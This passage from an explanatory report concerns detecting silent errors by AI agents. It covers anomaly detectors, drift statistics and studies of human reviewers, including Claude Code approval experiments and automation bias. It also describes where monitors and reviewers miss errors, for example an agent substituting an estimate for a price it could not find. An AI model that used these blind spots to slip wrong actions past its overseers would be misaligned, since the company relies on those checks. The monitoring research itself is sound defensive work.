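On the same runs, recalculation caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11. Adding the check for required calls to recalculation raised the catch rate to 96%. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in that dataset, so the fairer test is a later set of 120 runs, for which the checks stayed fixed. On that set, recalculation alone caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93% and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms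 in 64 runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.6%. Without any adjustment, the checks also caught all 110 failures on the Llama model.

These tasks suit recalculation because they end in a total that follows from the tool results. The total on the pump invoice is already correct, so recalculating it would change nothing. The check for required calls would help if the agent skipped the search for returns and somebody had listed that search as required. A company should install such checks, but they are part of automated validation, and the 1% of wrong payments in the example are those that remain after all automated validation.

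A flag can make a second attempt worthwhile. Dubey restarted 55 wrong runs from an earlier step. Restarting alone corrected 16%, compared with 45% when the agent was also told which check had failed. Adding the recalculated values did no better (36%).

### Three detectors with higher scores

Three other studies report much better results than Dubey's monitor achieved on outside data. They differ in what the detector learns from and how the researchers obtained bad runs.

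Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on good and bad runs to detect anomalous runs and locate where they first went wrong. To create the bad runs, they took 31,742 good ones, damaged one step in each and had a language model continue from there as if the damaged step were real. The detector caught 82% of the damaged runs, and 83% of its flags were right. It identified the exact step in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models without this training.

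About a third of these damaged runs contain only a detour or a loop, after which the agent still completes the task. Detecting them saves computing time but doesn't prevent any wrong decisions. Liu and colleagues also trained a detector without tasks in simulated physical environments. It recognised damaged runs in those tasks almost as well as a detector trained on them. But the same procedure had produced the damage in the training and test runs, so the result shows that the detector can work on a kind of task it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show whether a detector trained on artificial errors can recognise natural ones.

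*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), another single-author preprint, trained a detector on 5,752 normal plans. The detector compares a plan with its task and reconstructs the plan from a compressed summary. A poor match or reconstruction raises the anomaly score. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three invalid steps into good plans, such as closing a music app halfway through a task about finding new songs. The detector caught 91% of the altered plans with 94% precision, but did worse on plans of more than ten steps.

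Advani also tested it on two outside collections of faulty runs and caught 86% of the runs in one and 92% in the other. Neither collection contains normal runs, so these tests could not measure false alarms. A program that flags every run would score 100%, and two of the language models Advani tested as judges scored 100% on the smaller collection.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected runs from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, each made up of several agents. They reduced each run to 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of tools and the time taken. On the stock-market runs, a classifier trained on labelled examples was 98% accurate, and a detector fitted to normal runs alone reached 96%. On the writing runs, the figures were about 95% and 90%. (They give the size of the stock-market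 set as 4,275 runs, but their counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725.)

Much of this success comes from how the runs were labelled. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path that an expert had defined, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. A detector can recover most of that rule by counting steps and tools, and those counts were among the most influential features. Nobody labelled whether the final answer was right, so a run that reported the wrong share price could still count as normal, while one that looked up a supplier twice to be safe would count as anomalous.

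The misses are more informative than the accuracy. The classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalous stock-market runs, and the detector fitted to normal runs missed the same 13 and 3 more. The missed runs tended to be short and to depart slightly from the expected path, with no loop and no error. Of the runs in the data, they are the most similar to the payment for the pumps.

### Do damaged runs resemble real errors?

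A detector may recognise the damage instead of the error. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions that a set of planted faults should meet before anyone treats a score on it as evidence:

- The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
- A simple rule that looks only for traces of the editing cannot find it.
- Damaged and clean runs are statistically comparable.
- The labels do not depend on any detector.
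- People have confirmed that the fault is real.

Zhao and colleagues applied the five conditions to two datasets of their own, and neither met all of them. In one, each edit broke a regularity that every clean run obeyed, so a rule that checked only for that regularity found every fault. The edits in the other left no such marker, but several conditions remained undetermined and no person had validated the faults. They therefore treated neither dataset as evidence. Liu and colleagues had people review 500 of their damaged runs, and the reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the labels. That review tested whether the labels were right, but not whether the editing left traces.

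Length can mislead in the same way, even with natural failures. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a retailer. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Their activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after they removed the effect of length. On failures without a tool error, it reached 0.624, which is the most relevant figure for silent failures.

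Zhao and colleagues found a stronger effect in a collection of software-repair runs. Features that describe how the steps depend on each other appeared to add 0.147 to the AUROC when they adjusted for run length with a straight line. With a flexible curve, the change was −0.005, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether any real gain remained. On customer-service runs, where the failures occurred naturally, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 at any stage, even with the whole run to read.

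Researchers can also plant faults that raise no error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) focuses on such faults in databases. In one example, a step uses the previous day's exchange rates, so a report shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, but no test fails. Given the symptom in each case, seven commercial language models identified the source 48% of the time on average. A detector monitoring payments would have a harder task, because it would have no reported symptom to start from.

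In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) produced 250 faulty runs with ten types of fault. They tried to make the faults realistic by disturbing the tools and connections around the agents. The best language model they tested identified the right type in only 24.8% of cases. It almost never identified a bypassed guardrail, where a request that should have been blocked goes through and the log records a pass. Giving models a clean run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults, such as an oversized response, but not with the bypassed guardrail. A company wouldn't have a clean run, since it has no correct version of the payment to compare.

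The damaged runs probably make the detectors look much better than they are. Damage usually alters the course of a run, which is what the detectors measure, while a semantic error often leaves it intact. High scores on these runs are decent evidence that a detector will find loops, detours and cascading tool errors. The weak results of 3.8% on inaccurate information and an AUROC of 0.624 are better guides to how well it will find decisions that are wrong only in meaning.

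### How many flags are right

The test sets flatter the detectors in another way too, because about half of the runs in them are bad. In the payments example, 1% are, which lowers precision:

precision = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Here c is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. The published scores allow a rough estimate of f for each detector, and the formula then gives the precision at a base rate of 1%:

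| Detector | Bad runs in test | Catch rate | Precision in test | Estimated false-alarm rate | Precision if 1% are bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | 50% | 82% | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Advani | 46% | 91% | 94% | 5% | 16% |
| Pathak and colleagues, fitted to normal runs (stock market) | 62% | 96% | 98% | 3% | 23% |

The first row assumes that the published precision and catch rate describe only the damaged runs. Even if each detector worked as well on real errors as on its own test set, at least three out of four flags would be false alarms.

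Now suppose the company uses a detector on its 9,800 small payments, of which 98 are wrong. The detector catches 30% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it flags 29 of the wrong payments and 194 of the 9,702 correct ones, or about 223 in total. Its precision is 13%, which is 13 times the 1% error rate among all the small payments.

These invented rates are fairly generous. Dubey's monitor had a catch rate of 31% on ATBench with the alarm set for 5% false alarms. At that rate, the company would get about 516 flags, of which 30 would be right. At the rate from AFTraj-2K, about 5 of 490 flags would be right, which is no better than picking payments at random.

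Reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching extra errors does. If the detector caught all 98 wrong payments at the same 2% false-alarm rate, only a third of its flags would be right. If it still caught 30% but flagged only 0.3% of correct payments, half of its flags would be right. But stricter thresholds also miss more errors. When Naagarajan and Streif halved the false-alarm rate of their combined detector from 10% to 5%, its catch rate fell from 63% to 58%. At a base rate of 1%, that change would raise its precision from 6% to 10%.

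They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. The company could then review the runs with the highest scores first. How far down the list it should go depends on the detector's precision and on what an error costs. The detector would miss 69 of the 98 wrong small payments, but if many of those share a cause, they may still show up in the figures for the whole month.

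## Can a shift across many decisions reveal an error that no single case shows?

Some payments, such as rent and electricity, legitimately go out without a purchase order. If 5% of the company's payments normally have no purchase order, a detector that scores single runs won't flag one more as unusual, and a reviewer has little reason to stop it. But if the share rises to 8% in a week, the agent may have started approving invoices it used to refuse.

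Distribution monitoring looks for such changes without requiring anyone to know which decisions were wrong. The company sorts decisions into a few categories, for example approved with a matching purchase order, approved without one, refused, and sent to an exception route (a queue for cases that the normal rules don't cover). It records each category's share over a baseline period, then counts the same categories in each new period. A statistical test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. If it is, the company looks for the category or group of suppliers that changed.

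### Measuring the change

A common measure in industry is the population stability index, or PSI. It multiplies each category's change in share by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's share in the baseline and q is its share in the new window. Suppose the company uses two categories, payments without a matching purchase order (5%, then 8%) and all others (95%, then 92%). The PSI is 0.03 × ln(0.08/0.05) + (−0.03) × ln(0.92/0.95), or about 0.015. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means a significant change that requires action. The company would therefore do nothing, because 0.015 is well below 0.10.

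The G-test works with counts instead of shares, and measures how surprising they would be if nothing had changed. Suppose the baseline is a month of 10,000 payments and the new window is a week of 2,300. Together, 684 of the 12,300 payments had no matching order, or 5.56%. Applying that share to both periods gives the expected counts, in brackets:

| | No matching order | All others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
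| Baseline month | 500 (556) | 9,500 (9,444) | 10,000 |
| New week | 184 (128) | 2,116 (2,172) | 2,300 |

G = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and the sum runs over all four cells. G is 29.3. If nothing had changed, G would exceed 3.84 in 5% of weeks and reach 29.3 in fewer than one week in ten million. The company can be confident that something changed, but not that any payment is wrong. It has 184 unmatched payments and the baseline predicts 115, so someone has to read some of them to find out why there are more.

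A third measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares both periods with their average:

D = ½ Σ p × ln(p / a) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / a), where a = (p + q) / 2

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no category in common. For the payments it is 0.0019. When changes are small, it is about one eighth of the PSI, so its raw value is no easier to judge. But it still works when a category is empty in one of the periods, while the PSI would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.

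### Why the customary bands mislead

The bands at 0.10 and 0.25 ignore how many decisions are being compared. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives a threshold that takes the numbers into account, building on a result that Yurdakul and Naranjo published in 2021:

alarm level for the PSI = (1/n + 1/m) × critical value

The baseline contains n decisions and the window contains m. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the critical value is 3.84 for two categories, 9.49 for five and 16.92 for ten. The measured PSI for the company's week is 0.015, seven times the alarm level of about 0.002.

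The fixed bands raise false alarms when samples are small and miss real changes when samples are large. With ten categories and 100 decisions in each period, the correct alarm level is 0.338, and an unchanged process would exceed the customary warning level of 0.10 about 83% of the time. With 1,000 decisions in each period, the correct level is 0.034, so a warning that starts at 0.10 misses changes that are easy to detect with that much data. In one of Ba's invented examples, a bank's chatbot handles 5,000 messages a week, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is only 0.036, which counts as "little change", but G is about 90, far above the critical value of 9.49.

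The company could easily treat its baseline as exact and leave the 1/n out of the formula, which would ignore the chance variation in the baseline. With five categories and two periods of equal size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. Ba's paper is a single-author preprint, but this part follows from standard statistics, and simulations on unchanged data gave false-alarm rates close to 5%.

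A correct threshold can still be too sensitive to be useful. A company with a hundred times as many payments would get an alarm when the unmatched share rose from 5% to 5.2%, which may not be worth anyone's time. The company should also decide how large a change must be before it investigates.

### How long to collect before testing

A short window gives an early answer, but a small shift is hard to tell from chance. With the same baseline of 10,000 payments and a 5% false-alarm rate, the approximate chances of an alarm are:

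| Window | Payments | Alarm level for the PSI | Share rises from 5% to 6% | Share rises from 5% to 8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Working day | 460 | 0.0087 | 18% | 77% |
| Week | 2,300 | 0.0021 | 50% | over 99% |
| Month | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 87% | over 99% |

A monthly test will probably detect the smaller rise, but only after the month's payments have gone out. Long windows also dilute a shift that starts partway through. If the share jumps to 8% on a Thursday, the share for the whole working week is 6.2%. A company could reasonably run a daily test for large shifts and a monthly test for small ones.

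The baseline also needs a minimum length. Ba shows that no window is long enough to make up for a baseline that is too short, because the uncertainty about what was normal remains. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% nine times out of ten, the company needs at least 5,000 baseline payments, however long the window is.

Repeated tests produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, weekly tests have a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, and daily tests would raise about 13. Ba suggests accumulating the weekly results in a CUSUM, the running sum used for single runs, but does not develop the method.

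Monitoring many measures at once has the same effect. If the company tracks 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm in a given week is 64%. The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The company calculates each measure's p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing changed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on, then flags every measure up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%.

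The older Bonferroni correction holds every measure to the strictest limit, 0.05/20. In Ba's example with 50 measures, Benjamini-Hochberg flags six and Bonferroni five. (Ba writes that Bonferroni would flag only one, but five of the listed p-values are below its limit of 0.001.)

Neither correction helps if the payments within a window are linked, because the tests treat every payment as separate evidence. If one supplier sends 69 invoices for a single building project that has no purchase order, that one event makes the week look just like the one in the example.

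### Finding what moved

G is a sum, so the company can see how much each category contributes. In the chatbot example, messages about balances account for about 61% of G. Ba suggests investigating any category that contributes more than twice an even share, so the threshold is 40% when there are five categories. Ba also uses the sign of a contribution to tell whether the category grew or shrank, but that doesn't work when both periods are samples. Three of the chatbot's categories shrank, and their contributions are also positive. Comparing each category's share in the two periods directly is safer.

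The next step is to split the decisions into groups, such as subsidiaries, countries or types of purchase. Suppose one subsidiary accounts for 10% of the company's payments, and its unmatched share rises from 5% to 12% in a week. Because the share for the other 90% of payments stays at 5%, the overall share rises only to 5.7%, which gives a G of 1.8 and no alarm. For the subsidiary alone, G is 13.8.

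Testing within groups also helps to show whether the agent's behavior changed or the mix of cases did. Suppose 2% of payments for goods and 17% of payments for services have no matching order. If services make up 20% of payments, 5% of all payments have no matching order. If the company starts buying more services and they reach 40% of payments, the overall share rises to 8%, even though the agent treats both kinds of invoice as before. A test within each group would find no change, so the company would know to look at its purchasing instead.

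The company can't keep splitting its payments into smaller groups, because each group adds another test and small groups contain too few cases. A common rule, which Ba repeats, is that every expected count should be at least 5. The company makes only about 46 large payments a week, and at a 5% rate it would expect 2.3 of them to be unmatched. That is too few for a weekly test, even though large payments cause just over half of the losses in the example. Over a month, the expected number is 10, which is enough for the test but too few to detect small changes.

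Outcomes for two groups can also diverge while every decision follows the rules. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulated lender with 200 credit-scoring components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had thinner credit records, so estimates of its risk were less certain, and the components gradually became more averse to uncertainty. Each component treated applicants with the same score alike and passed its own check every time, but the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The simulation was designed to produce such a gap, so the size of the gap is not evidence about real lenders, but the result shows why a company should compare outcomes between groups as well as over time.

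### Two simulations of drift

This kind of monitoring is rarely tested on live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The evidence on agents here comes from two simulations, neither of which used a language model.

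The first is also by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI lab. Their simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of which was prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions. The other compared the whole distribution of actions with the expected one, using a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. The company's payments would score 0.997, which looks reassuring if nobody has worked out a proper threshold. Both monitors saw 400 decisions per step, and their thresholds allowed false alarms in at most 5% of clean episodes. The agents' behaviour drifted in half of the 200 episodes, and the researchers recorded how long before a violation each monitor raised its alarm. They defined a violation as prohibited actions exceeding 10% of the total.

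The monitor of the whole distribution gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for the one that counted prohibited actions. Most of this difference comes from the experiment's design. For the first 70 steps of the drift, the researchers changed only the shares of permitted actions, so the counter had nothing to detect. If prohibited actions had become more common from the start, the counter might well have been as fast or faster. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say the result does not prove that their monitor is better in general, and they have not yet compared their score with simpler measures such as the PSI.

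The constructed case is still the relevant one for semantically wrong decisions, because these decisions are permitted actions. A count of prohibited actions would stay at zero no matter how many pumps the company paid for and returned.

The second simulation, in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), concerns a shift in an agent's reasons. An agent might keep approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, and a monitor of outcomes would show no change. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore propose monitoring the agent's stated reasoning. Software converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists from baseline runs, and measures the angle between that average and the average of the latest 100 runs.

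Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor on 17 simulated agents and injected drift into seven. It flagged all seven and none of the other ten. However, randomly generated lists of numbers stood in for the agents' explanations, and the results come from a single random seed. The injected drift was also so large that the seven agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and ten unaltered agents are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. The simulation shows that the calculation works on artificial data, but it doesn't show that an agent's explanations shift when its decisions go wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

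Their more useful finding is that a common shortcut for calibrating the threshold can cause false alarms. For the most critical agents, the baseline had 500 runs and each new window had 100. The shortcut splits the baseline into two halves of 250 and sets the threshold from the difference between them. Averages over 250 runs vary less than averages over 100, so the threshold was too low, and about 90% of unchanged agents in this class exceeded it. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 instead brought the false-alarm rate back to the intended level. As with the PSI bands, the threshold did not match the number of decisions.

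### Errors that move nothing

The payment for the returned pumps had a matching purchase order, so it falls into the largest category and barely changes the unmatched share. To find such errors, the company has to track a measure they affect, and there have to be enough of them to shift it.

A monitor could track how many invoices the agent refuses. Suppose the agent normally refuses 200 a month, 40 of them because the goods were returned. If it stops looking up returns, refusals fall to 160. Compared with a baseline month, G is 4.5, just above the critical value of 3.84. A single week of data would probably be too little to detect the drop. If only 10 refusals a month concerned returned goods, the total would fall from 200 to 190 and G would be about 0.3. Chance alone would produce a larger value more than half the time. At $400 each, paying those 10 invoices would cost the company $4,000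 a month, and the monitor would be unlikely to detect the error in any given month.

### A wrong or outdated baseline

If the agent had never looked up returns, the baseline would be 160 refusals a month, and every later month would match it. Distribution monitoring detects change, so it can't detect an error that was there from the first day.

The company therefore has to check the baseline before relying on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj require a baseline to cover the agent's full range of tasks, including unusual ones, and to contain at least 500 runs for the most critical agents. People must also review at least 10% of the runs, which means 50 reviews for a baseline of 500. At the rates in the payments example, where 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 reviews have a 22% chance of finding at least one error. Reviewing 10% of a month's payments would take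 1,000 reviews, cost $10,000, and find on average 5 of the 10 errors among them. Random audits of later decisions can also expose an erroneous baseline.

A sound baseline eventually becomes outdated, but replacing it automatically, for instance by always comparing this week with last week, can let a slow drift pass unnoticed. If the unmatched share rises by 0.3 percentage points a week, each weekly comparison has about an 8% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% chance when nothing has changed. After ten weeks the share has reached 8%, which a comparison with the original baseline would show immediately. The company should keep the baseline fixed until it has a reason to change it, and should then keep the old one for later audits.

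One good reason is a shift that the company has investigated and found legitimate, such as the growth in services. Regular cycles are different. A month-end week will always differ from an average one, so the company can compare it with earlier month-end weeks instead.

Another reason is a change to the agent itself. When a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and validate the agent again before using it. They also require validation after an edit to the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). That is strict for an agent that pays suppliers, since people would have to make the payments in the meantime. If the company keeps the agent running, staff have to review more of its decisions by hand until there is a new baseline. At 2,300 payments a week, collecting the 5,000 needed to detect a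 one-point rise takes a little over two weeks.

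## How often do human reviewers catch an error that looks right?

The payments example assumes that a reviewer catches half of the wrong payments, but that figure is invented. In experiments with people who supervise AI agents, the catch rate ranges from about 5% to 75%, depending on the error and on how the person checks. The participants approved commands, tested computer code or judged answers from the web. None of them reviewed payments, so the results can show whether 50% is plausible but not what the actual rate for payments is.

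### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

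The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

The testers' value as a backstop depends mostly on how many of the classifier's misses they caught. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 2% to 11%. Still, the testers added very little, because they mostly caught commands that the classifier also blocked.

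Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The most important limitation for semantically wrong decisions is that the commands were obviously dangerous, so the experiment measured whether people read the prompt, not whether they can recognise a plausible error once they read it.

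In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence, because most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too. In the payments example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of payments.

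Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

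### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested errors much more like the payment for the pumps. Each of their 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two it failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

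Participants had to get the checks to pass before they could move on, so they had little choice but to deal with the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39%. They recognised another 4 but didn't manage to fix them. A payment reviewer only has to recognise the error and stop the payment, so the comparable catch rate is 32 of 71, or 45%.

How often participants fixed the error varied widely between tasks. One program was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. Another calculated what gym members owed but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 fixed it. That is encouraging, because an ignored refund resembles an ignored return. However, participants knew there was a refund rule to test because it was in the task description, whereas the pump invoice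 contains no mention of a return.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better warning. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed.

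Participants did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example from the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero, and 26 of the 28 fixes came in these 40 cases. Participants misread the results of 5 of the 35 tests that exposed the defect.

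Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reviews catch more. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

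A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between, and one said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Participants checked about as often as before but chose better tests. A clerk who approves payments rarely gets such feedback, because unnoticed errors don't get reported.

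### Answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and watched it work. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In 6 of those, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Half of those participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

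The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third was a specification, which listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether each answer was correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly |
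|---|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed them little besides that process.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the agent's full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for the other four. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants who accepted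 a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface. With 12 participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly more certain, but it is worrying for an interface built to help people find errors.

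The 54% is close to the figure in the payments example, although the participants had much easier conditions. They knew their job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one and could search the web. Also, half of the answers were wrong, compared with 1% of the payments.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring, where people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, and complacency, where they monitor a reliable system less closely.

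Much of this is sensible behaviour. If the agent is right 99 times out of 100, a clerk who approves everything is right just as often and saves much effort. The habit grows stronger with each correct payment. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One had checked the work at first but stopped once it proved good. Others said they realised how little they had been checking only when something visibly went wrong.

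Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies in which experts also relied too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field. They also apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to agents. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. A clerk who only approves the agent's payments may gradually forget how returns and credits normally work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the agent, but their position paper does not test this.

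Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made pathologists' automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent, according to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

### When errors are rare

In the experiments with code and web answers, at least a third of the outputs contained an error that raised no alarm. Psychologists have studied what happens when errors are much rarer, mostly by asking people to search pictures for a target. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed far more targets when few pictures contained one, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures had one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

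When people rarely find anything, they appear to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with the catch rate, which fits this explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people, compared targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Some laboratory misses may also be hasty keypresses, which people correct if they get the chance.

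The effect is not confined to untrained volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

The frequency of each kind of error also matters. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency. If 100 of the company's 10,000 monthly payments are wrong, and 10 of those are for returned goods, the overall error rate is 1% but that kind of error has a frequency of only 0.1%.

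Reading an invoice is different from looking for a knife in an X-ray image, so these miss rates don't carry over directly. If the same tendency applies, though, a 50% catch rate looks optimistic for a clerk who reads all 10,000 payments. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, the clerk would find about 14 of the 100 wrong payments instead of 50.

Better automated checks could also make the clerk worse at catching errors. If a second checking model reduced the wrong payments from 100 to 20, only one payment in 500 would be wrong, and the clerk would have even less reason to expect an error. By contrast, a detector gives the clerk more reason to expect an error in the payments it flags. At the 13% precision calculated earlier for small payments, about one flagged payment in eight is wrong, so a 50% catch rate is more plausible for a clerk who reads that short list.

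People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to fix it, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms. Planted test cases use the same principle, since they make the errors reviewers see more frequent.

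### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank had to distribute about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of its client Revlon, a cosmetics company. To complete a restructuring of the loans, staff also had to enter a principal payment in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. The principal was supposed to go to an internal account, but Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money.

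Three people approved the transaction without noticing the error. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver reviews it last. The amounts looked right because each lender received exactly what Revlon owed it.

Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren’t Enough* explains that Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode that default. A screenshot in Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* shows that the user entered an internal account in the field for the principal. According to BTW Media, all three people believed that this one field was enough to override the default, although the operating instructions required three fields. The last warning before release did not include the total or mention that principal would leave the bank.

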